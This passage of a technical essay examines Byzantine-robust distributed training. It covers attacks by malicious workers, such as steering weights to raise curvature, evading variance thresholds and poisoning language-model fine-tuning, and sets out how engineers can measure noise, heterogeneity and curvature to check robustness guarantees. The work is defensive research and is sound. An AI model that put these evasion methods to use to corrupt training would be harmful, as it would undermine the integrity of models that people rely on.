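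The Byzantine worker can use this to move the weights along the curve uv = 1. It always sends −v in the first coordinate, which makes u grow, and in the second it sends the value that keeps the product at 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in about 5,000 rounds. The honest workers' average loss stays at ½ and its gradient stays at zero, so the theorem's conclusion holds at every point along the curve, but the curvature and G² both rise from 2 to 100. After about 10,000 rounds the curvature passes 200, above which gradient descent is unstable at this learning rate.

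The attack depends on how the data are divided among workers. If every honest worker held both examples and computed its exact gradient, they would all send zero at (1, 1), and one Byzantine worker could not move the median. A bound that holds along an honest run may therefore be enough when workers' data are alike. When the data differ, the guarantee also requires a proof that an attacker cannot push the run out of the region where the bound holds.

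### The comparison with ordinary training

It may seem unfair to ask more of a theorem about robust aggregation than of textbook theorems about stochastic gradient descent. Those theorems also assume a finite L and a bounded variance, and engineers train networks every day without knowing L or the variance bound.

I think the difference lies in what other evidence the engineer has.

Without an attacker, a wrong value of L usually shows up in training. The loss rises, and the engineer lowers the learning rate. Engineers can rely on watching the loss and testing the model, and the theorem mainly explains why training works. An attacker can look for places where an assumption fails and choose damage that does not show in the loss, as in the two-weight example. Tests then provide much less assurance, so engineers have to rely more on the theorem.

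The comparison is fairer when the Byzantine workers are broken rather than malicious. Hardware faults aren't chosen to exploit weaknesses in the aggregation rule, so tests with realistic faults are decent evidence of how the rule will perform. An operator that trains on its own machines in a locked data centre can reasonably accept an unverified L, but accepting it is harder to justify when anyone with a phone can take part.

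Karimireddy and colleagues call most existing guarantees "practically irrelevant" because the guarantees rely on extremely large batches or unrealistic assumptions. Their own theorem requires a finite L and σ, which they treat as standard. These assumptions are weaker, but nobody can verify them in advance for a deep network either.

### Design from a conditional theorem

A designer can learn from a theorem which changes help, even when its constants are unknown. Worker momentum is the best example. Methods without memory provably keep a permanent error, which suggests adding momentum, and worker momentum reduces the variance of independent noise by the same factor whatever σ is. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault found its benefit independently in experiments, so the discovery was not due to theory alone.

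In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues increase the batch size during training, up to order 1/δ², where δ is the desired precision. They note that the true gradient is usually large early in training, so noisy estimates from small batches are good enough. As the gradient shrinks, the same noise makes it easier for Byzantine workers to distort the update.

Neither rule gives a specific value, because the batch size needed for a given precision depends on σ and the largest safe β depends on L. A conditional theorem is a good reason to compute momentum at the workers instead of the server, but it doesn't justify telling a customer that the finished system withstands five attackers out of 25.

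### The claim that large models cannot be made secure

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, go further. They argue that a large model cannot be both highly accurate and secure, even if its developers measure everything they could wish to. They make a parallel argument about privacy. The argument about security has five premises:

- Large models need data from users, and much of it is unverified. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ in a decade. Social media conversations made up half of the training data for Google's PaLM language model.
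- High accuracy requires a model to memorise a great deal, and therefore to have a great many parameters.
- Users disagree. They complete "vaccines are" in different ways, and collecting more text from each of them does not change that.
- Secure training is unlikely to be easier than estimating the mean of many vectors when some are false.
- No method can estimate this mean accurately if honest vectors differ widely.

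They prove a version of the last premise. Suppose N users send vectors of length at most Δ, and f of the users are malicious. For a unit vector u, let N − f users send −Δu and the other f send Δu. If the smaller group is malicious, the honest mean is −Δu. If f members of the larger group are malicious, the honest mean is 2fΔ/(N − f) away from −Δu. As in the proof of the breakdown point, the server receives the same vectors in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least fΔ/(N − f).

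El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to be about √d for a model with d parameters. With 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in a thousand, the squared error of any method can then be as large as 10⁶.

A squared error of 10⁶ is small relative to the vectors, because it corresponds to an error of length 1,000 in vectors of length 1,000,000. The relative error is 0.1%, the same as the share of malicious users, and it would be 0.1% for a model of any size.

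A small relative error can still be serious when honest vectors nearly cancel. If about half of the users send Δu and the rest send −Δu, the honest mean may lie slightly on either side of zero, and the server cannot tell which. This happens near a stationary point. The strength of the thesis therefore depends less on the number of parameters than on how strongly users disagree relative to the average gradient, which nobody knows before training.

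The fourth premise is also weaker than it looks. If each user's loss is ‖θ − xₙ‖², then training a model means computing the mean of the vectors xₙ. A method that trained *every* model securely would therefore estimate every mean securely, but this does not show that training a particular language model is as hard as the worst case.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, which shares several authors with the impossibility paper, proves that the two problems are equivalent in its setting and uses this to obtain positive results. When fewer than a third of the participants are Byzantine, one of its methods guarantees a final gradient of at most order K. No method in that setting can guarantee less than 2f/h times K, where f is the number of Byzantine participants and h is the number of honest ones. With one Byzantine participant in a thousand, this limit is about 0.2% of K. Some error is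 therefore unavoidable, but this does not rule out useful training if K is finite and not too large.

The proof above can apply even when users submit text to a language model, rather than the arbitrary vectors the theorem allows. The malicious users in the proof send only vectors that honest users might also have sent, so poisoned data would be enough if honest data can produce such vectors. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite a proof that poisoned data can do roughly as much harm as false gradients, but it covers linear and logistic regression under assumptions that include convexity.

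Better aggregation rules only partly answer the thesis. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* reports that its filter, described earlier, defeats many existing poisoning attacks and loses little accuracy without an attack. Such a filter helps when honest noise is spread over many directions. But the users in the proof disagree along a single direction, so no filter can distinguish an honest minority from an attack.

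El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept that training can be secure if most users are honest, all users' data follow the same distribution and each user supplies enough of it. But they warn that generative AI makes fake accounts so easy to create that malicious users may not remain a minority. As remedies, they propose large public datasets of human judgments and ways to verify that each account belongs to a different person. If verification reduced the malicious share from 1% to 0.1%, the smallest error that any method could guarantee would fall about tenfold.

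## Checks before and during training

Verifying accounts helps keep f small. Engineers have to measure the other constants, σ, G, B and L, which is easiest before the real run, when they can make sure every worker is honest.

### A pilot run on trusted data

In a pilot, the engineer simulates the workers on trusted data and trains the intended model with the intended batch size, optimiser and learning rate. The learning rate matters because *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) found that noise measurements agree between runs with different batch sizes but not between runs with different learning rates. At regular checkpoints, the engineer freezes the parameters and does the following:

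1. Each simulated worker computes gradients on M fresh batches, which gives σ and a list of noise lengths.
2. Each worker computes the gradient on all its data, which gives the length of the true gradient and the spread between workers.
3. The engineer takes one training step and recomputes the gradient on the same data, which gives the curvature along that step.
4. The engineer applies the aggregation rule to the honest vectors alone and records how far its output lies from their mean.

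With n workers, each checkpoint requires computing nM batch gradients and making two passes over the data. Step 4 requires no new gradients and would show that the median fails on rare digits.

Dahan and Levy point out that tuning worker momentum requires both σ and f, but the pilot can supply only σ. In federated learning, the operator must also guess how the data will differ between workers. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, draw each worker's share from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter controls how uneven the shares are. A pilot that divides data this way measures G and B for the guessed division, and the real division may be worse.

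### Estimating the noise and the gradient length

Suppose that M gradients g₁, …, g_M at the same parameters have the average ḡ. Then

s² = (1/(M − 1)) · Σ ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖²

is an unbiased estimate of σ². The engineer needs to store only the sum of the vectors and the sum of their squared lengths. A full covariance matrix is much more expensive. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that computing it exactly, even for one layer, takes the whole dataset at every time point, and uses a low-rank estimate from a batch instead.

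The gradient length is harder to estimate. Suppose the true gradient has length 1, σ is 10, and 13 honest workers send one gradient each. Averaging reduces the noise variance from 100 to 100/13, or 7.7, but this remainder adds to the squared length of the average:

E‖ḡ‖² = ‖∇F‖² + σ²/M = 1 + 7.7 = 8.7

The average therefore has a length of about 2.9, and dividing σ by it gives a variance-to-norm ratio of 3.4 instead of 10. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) proves this formula for batches of examples and corrects the squared length by subtracting the estimated noise. The result is ‖ḡ‖² − s²/M, which is 1 on average here.

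The uncorrected ratio is always too optimistic. Even if the true gradient is zero, the average of M gradients has length about σ/√M, so the ratio rarely exceeds √M. For minimum-diameter averaging with one Byzantine worker out of 18, the ratio must be below 6.0. The uncorrected ratio from 17 honest workers would be at most about 4.1, so the condition would seem to hold even at a stationary point, where it fails.

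The corrected estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. If the noise is spread evenly over r directions, its variance is

(4/M)·‖∇F‖²·σ²/r + 2σ⁴/(M(M − 1)·r)

In the example, this gives a standard deviation of about 0.13 for r = 10,000 and 1.3 for r = 100. With r = 100, the estimate is often negative even though the true squared length is 1. *Locally Optimal Descent for Dynamic Stepsize Scheduling* (2023) describes the same two regimes. The variance falls like 1/M when the gradient is long and like 1/M² when it is near zero, but the noise also has a larger effect near zero. A negative estimate means only that the gradient is too short to measure with M batches.

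*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* shows how to get both quantities almost for free in ordinary distributed training, by comparing gradient lengths before and after averaging. For a small batch b and a large batch b′,

‖∇F‖² ≈ (b′·‖g_b′‖² − b·‖g_b‖²)/(b′ − b)

With 13 workers, b′ is 13b. The expected squared lengths in the example are 101 before averaging and 8.69 after, and (13 · 8.69 − 101)/12 is 1. According to *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024), making the small batch smaller always reduces the standard error for the same number of examples, while the size of the large batch has no effect. To save computation, the paper measures gradients for single examples only in the normalisation layers of transformers.

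These papers report the noise scale, which is the noise variance for a single example divided by the squared gradient length. Dividing the noise scale by b and taking the square root gives the variance-to-norm ratio for batches of b examples. For example, a noise scale of 3,200 with batches of 32 gives a ratio of 10.

Dividing one unbiased estimate by another does not give an unbiased ratio. For example, a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom has mean r, but its reciprocal has mean 1/(r − 2) rather than 1/r. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) uses this fact to calculate the noise scale at the start of fine-tuning. With r = 4, the ratio is on average twice as large as it should be. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* therefore smooths the two estimates over many steps before dividing them.

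### Estimating heterogeneity, tails and curvature

Each checkpoint gives the squared length N of the average gradient and the spread V of the workers' full gradients around it. The (G, B) condition requires V ≤ G² + B²N at every checkpoint. Suppose three checkpoints have N = 100, 10 and 1 and V = 60, 9 and 4. For any chosen B², G² is then the largest value of V − B²N. For the trimmed mean with two Byzantine workers out of 20, the heterogeneity floor κG²/(1 − κB²) is

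| B² | G² | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.57 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 |

The measurements are the same in each row, so an engineer should search for the pair with the lowest floor, much as Allouah and colleagues did for logistic regression.

If full gradients take too much compute, each worker can average M batches, but the remaining noise then looks like heterogeneity. It adds (σ²/M)·(h − 1)/h to V, where h is the number of honest workers. With σ = 10, M = 4 and 13 honest workers that all hold the same data, G appears to be 4.8 although it is zero. The engineer has to subtract this term as well.

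The engineer can check the tails of the noise by repeating the test that Zhang and colleagues ran on BERT and recording what share of the variance estimate comes from the single largest deviation. Few pilots are large enough to rule out rare extremes. Suppose the noise usually has length 1, but one batch in 10,000 produces noise of length 1,000. Then σ² is about 101. A pilot with 1,000 batches has a 90% chance of missing every extreme batch, in which case the estimate of σ² would be 1.

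The curvature along a step is the change in the gradient divided by the length of the step. Both gradients need to come from the same batch, because with different batches, σ = 10 and a step of length 0.01, noise alone would produce an apparent curvature of about 1,400, even if the loss were linear. Using the same batch requires one extra gradient computation per step. It measures the curvature of that batch's loss, so measuring the curvature of the average loss requires large batches or the full data. The largest value measured during training is only a lower bound on L.

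### How false reports distort the estimates

In the real run, some of the n vectors the server receives may be false. Suppose there are 18 workers, five of them Byzantine, and the honest gradients are identically distributed with σ = 10. If the five Byzantine workers send exactly the honest mean, the σ estimated from all 18 vectors falls to 8.4. If they all send the same vector at a distance of 100 from the honest mean, the estimate rises to 47, and it grows without limit as that distance increases.

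When f is below half of n, false reports can lower the estimated σ by at most about 30%, because adding vectors never reduces the sum of squared distances from the mean. The variance-to-norm ratio is easier to falsify. If the five Byzantine workers all send the same very long vector, the noise and gradient estimates both grow with it, and the corrected ratio ends up near 1.8 whether the true ratio is 10 or 1,000.

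A server can use this asymmetry. Let Q be the sum of squared distances of all received vectors from their common mean. The honest workers' own sum is at most Q, so the definition of κ gives

‖R − x̄‖² ≤ κQ/(n − f)

where R is the output of the rule and x̄ the honest mean. If the right side is below ‖R‖², the update has a positive component along x̄. The server can check this in every round, and it needs to trust only its value of f. For the trimmed mean with one Byzantine worker out of 20, κ is 0.35, so the check passes as long as Q/19 is below about 2.8‖R‖².

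An attacker cannot make this check pass falsely, but a single distant vector makes it fail, so a failure doesn't show that the honest workers' vectors are far apart. Even when the check passes, x̄ is only the honest average for one round of batches, and it can point away from the true gradient if the noise is large.

Combining all parameters into one measurement can also hide an attack. *LEGATO* (2021) compared gradient norms in two layers of a network with and without Byzantine workers. The attack greatly increased the variance of the norms in a convolutional layer but had a much smaller effect in a dense layer, so recording each layer separately may help a server detect more.

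### Measuring despite false reports

The most direct remedy is to keep a trusted dataset at the server. The server can then compute its own gradients at the parameters the real run visits, and from them σ, the gradient length and the curvature, without using any worker's report. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier defences that compare updates with a small representative dataset or with a reference model trained on public data.

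The server's trusted dataset has to be clean and representative, and it may also need to be large. If σ is 10 for batches of 32 and the true gradient has length 1, the server needs 12,800 examples to reduce the error in its own gradient to 0.5. The server also can't measure G or B with this dataset because it doesn't hold the workers' data. If the trusted data lack a dialect or a disease that only a few workers have in their data, honest updates that reflect it will look suspicious.

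Another option is a variance estimate that tolerates some false vectors. The squared distance between two honest gradients averages 2σ² when workers' data are alike, so half the median squared distance over all pairs estimates σ². With five Byzantine workers out of 18, 78 of the 153 pairs contain only honest workers, so the median must lie within the range of honest distances. With six, only 66 pairs are entirely honest, so the attackers can control the median. If workers' data differ, the estimate includes both gradient noise and the differences between workers.

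The variance filters described earlier need a threshold, which engineers have to calculate from clean samples that they may not have. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* adds that attackers can exploit a generous threshold, as the HiDRA attack does by placing false vectors just below it. The paper's own filter has no such threshold and normally stops when the largest variance no longer changes between iterations.

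This filter still needs the Byzantine fraction ε as an input. The proof requires ε to be at most 1/12, or two workers out of 25, although the filter also worked in experiments with 20% Byzantine workers. The proof also requires the honest vectors to be stable, meaning roughly that removing a small share of them hardly moves their mean. It bounds the error at √20·(2/ε + 2) times the honest standard deviation in the direction where the honest vectors vary most, or 188 times at ε = 5%. The filter may do far better in practice, but the server cannot use the bound to certify an update.

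Replication lets the server identify the correct gradient without relying on statistics. If 2f + 1 workers compute the gradient on the same batch and at most f are Byzantine, the honest ones return the same vector and form a majority. With f = 5, each batch needs 11 workers, so 22 workers process two batches per round instead of 22. More efficient schemes use coding theory, but Guerraoui and colleagues note that these also require honest workers to share the same training set. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that replication does not work with private data. Honest workers with different hardware may also return slightly different results, so the server has to tolerate small differences, which an attacker can exploit.

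If the server has the data, it can instead recompute a random sample of batches. If it checks 1% of batches, a worker that cheats every round has a 5% chance of going undetected for 300 rounds. Neither method measures σ or L.

El Mhamdi and colleagues use an estimate of L as a filter in their system with several servers. A worker estimates locally what the next model should be, receives a model from one server and computes a new gradient on it. It then calculates

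k = ‖new gradient − old gradient‖ / ‖local estimate − old model‖

and accepts the model if k is below a quantile of the values from earlier rounds. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, this is the 75th percentile. The filter screens models that servers send to workers, but El Mhamdi and colleagues cite an earlier system that used the same idea to screen workers' gradients.

The filter requires the total number of servers to be more than three times the number of Byzantine servers, because false models can fill the lower part of the list. It also assumes identically distributed data and a network with bounded delays. Even if every server is honest and k doesn't drift, about a quarter of the models have a k above the 75th percentile. If curvature rises during training, the filter rejects more of the honest models. With small batches, k may mostly reflect noise, for the same reason as in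 the pilot.

A server can also send a model that is very far away but has a similar gradient, which makes k small. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore add a second filter that limits the distance between the received model and the local estimate. That limit depends on the Lipschitz coefficient, so the worker again needs a constant it cannot verify.

The server can also follow each worker over many rounds. Over T rounds, an honest worker's deviations add up to about σ√T and a constant bias b adds up to bT, so a bias of σ/10 exceeds the noise after about 100 rounds. In the experiments of *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), workers using the "A Little Is Enough" attack drifted steadily away from the honest ones until they crossed a threshold and the server excluded them. The threshold came only from gradient lengths at random initialisation, so honest workers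 may cross it if gradients become noisier later. An honest worker with unusual data also drifts steadily and could be excluded too.

Privacy protection can make all these comparisons harder. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes the conflict between robust rules, which need access to individual updates, and privacy mechanisms, which hide them. Its protocol finds an approximate coordinate-wise median by counting how many values lie below a series of trial values, and reveals only noisy counts. Similar counts could locate the quartiles and give a rough spread for each coordinate, but every extra count uses up some of the privacy budget.

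### Simulated attacks

A pilot run without attackers follows the trajectory of honest training. The engineer can repeat the measurements with simulated Byzantine workers to see what an attack would change.

Xu and colleagues describe how to estimate a rule's resilience in such a simulation. Their convergence theorem assumes a looser form of the (α, f)-resilience behind the variance-to-norm condition. At every point, the rule's output R must satisfy

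⟨E[R], ∇F⟩ ≥ ρ·‖∇F‖² and E‖R‖² ≤ c₁·‖∇F‖² + c₂

where ρ stands for 1 − sin α. At each checkpoint, they compute ∇F from all the honest data, freeze the model, and replay the round M times with fresh batches and newly generated false vectors. The average of ⟨R, ∇F⟩/‖∇F‖² estimates the alignment, and resampling gives a lower confidence limit for it. The smallest of these limits over all checkpoints is the estimate of ρ. To find c₁ and c₂, they fit a line that lies above the upper confidence limits for E‖R‖² at every checkpoint.

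With 64 replays, 300 honest workers and batches of 50, one checkpoint takes as much computation as 16 passes over MNIST. The 2,000-step training run takes 500 passes, so ten checkpoints add about a third to its computation.

For rules with a known κ, Xu and colleagues also derive the constants from κ, σ and G. Simulation is more useful for centred clipping, which has no finite κ if its clipping length τ is fixed. Suppose 16 honest workers send 0, four Byzantine workers send 5, and τ is 10. The rule clips nothing and returns 1, although the honest workers' variance is zero.

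A positive lower limit for ρ applies only to the simulated attack at the chosen checkpoints. Xu and colleagues say that valid confidence intervals are hard to obtain for a real deployment, because the true gradient is unknown and the attack may adapt. In practice, they tune the learning rate and momentum under an attack they consider severe, in which Byzantine workers send the honest mean with its sign reversed.

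Their own comparisons show that a method's accuracy under one attack can be a poor guide to its accuracy under another. On CIFAR-10 with 20% Byzantine workers, Byz-AdaVR-EF21, which uses Adam-style momentum, reached 62.5% accuracy under the sign-reversal attack used for tuning. When the Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels instead, its accuracy was 11–13%, barely better than guessing.

A stress test should therefore include several kinds of attack and search for the most harmful strength of each. At a frozen checkpoint this search takes little compute, because the engineer can reuse the honest gradients and change only the false vectors. But biases that add up over time can't be seen in a single round, so some attacks have to run for the whole pilot. In these runs the engineer needs to record curvature and heterogeneity as well as accuracy, because in the two-weight network the attacker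 raised the curvature from 2 to 100 without changing the honest loss.

### Practice in language-model training

Monitoring in the largest open training runs mostly covers reliability. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 8.6 billion parameters over the internet for 40 days, using 330 contributor nodes in a run that anyone could join. They monitored hardware use, gradient values before clipping, and how often workers succeeded in averaging their weights. They also compared the training loss with that of a centralised run and found that the two were close throughout. An admission service checks the software package of each node that joins, to deter malicious behaviour.

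An engineer could estimate σ and the tails from the unclipped gradient values. But a false update of normal length may not change any of these indicators, so a successful run with many node failures does not show that the system would withstand an attack. With the package check, trust rests on the software and on whatever prevents a node from changing it after admission, rather than on statistics. The usual theorems also fit this system poorly, because each worker takes several optimiser steps alone and occasionally averages a small part of its weights with others. The engineer would therefore have to measure the spread of weights as well as gradients.

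*Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on volunteers' computers and addresses nodes that crash, leave or lose their connection. It reports training time and throughput. The other nodes can route around a crashed node because it sends nothing, whereas a Byzantine node sends something plausible.

Fine-tuning studies do simulate attackers. In their paper on hypergraph message passing, Li and colleagues fine-tune Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 on news and question-answering data. Their method improves accuracy by 1.2% and lowers perplexity by 13% compared with existing defences. They also report semantic entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about meaning. These three metrics measure the result of training under the simulated attacks, and none of them estimates σ, G or B.

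These constants are harder to measure when fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), as Li and colleagues do. LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the model unchanged but changes both gradients, as in the two-weight network, so σ and L depend on how the run scales the matrices. *Beware of the Batch Size* also studies LoRA and does estimate a noise scale, but uses it to choose a batch size.

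### What a pass or a failure shows

Every pass in this table covers only the points, rounds and attacks that the engineer measured.

| Check | Assumption tested | Trust required | A pass shows | A failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and gradient length in a pilot | Bounded variance; variance-to-norm condition | Pilot data resemble the real data | The condition held at the checkpoints | The theorem does not cover those points; training may still work |
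| Worker spread in a pilot | G and B | The guessed division of data | These G and B covered the checkpoints | The floor is too high, or κB² is too large for the theorem |
| Noise lengths | Finite, measurable variance | Enough batches to include rare extremes | No extremes in the sample | The estimate of σ is unreliable |
| Curvature along steps | Smoothness | Same learning rate and optimiser as the real run | L was large enough for the measured steps | The learning rate is too high for the theorem |
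| Rule on honest vectors alone | Little bias without an attack | Pilot data include the rare cases | The rule stayed close to the honest mean | The rule loses information even without attackers |
| Bound from Q in each round | Honest workers agree closely enough | The value of f | The update agreed with the honest mean in that round | Honest workers disagree, or someone sent an outlier |
| Trusted data at the server | Noise, gradient length and curvature in the real run | Clean, representative data | The constants held for the trusted data | The constants are too large, or the trusted data differ |
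| Robust variance estimate | Spread of honest gradients | The value of f; similar data | The typical spread was small | Noise, heterogeneity or too many attackers |
| Repeated computation | None; it checks the reports | Shared data; an honest majority for each batch | The reported gradients were correct | A false report or a numerical difference |
| Lipschitz filter | Smoothness of successive models | Mostly honest history; similar data; bounded delays | The gradient changed no faster than usual | A false model, noise or rising curvature |
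| Simulated attacks | Alignment with the true gradient under attack | The simulated attacks are as harmful as real ones | The rule withstood those attacks | A specific attack works |
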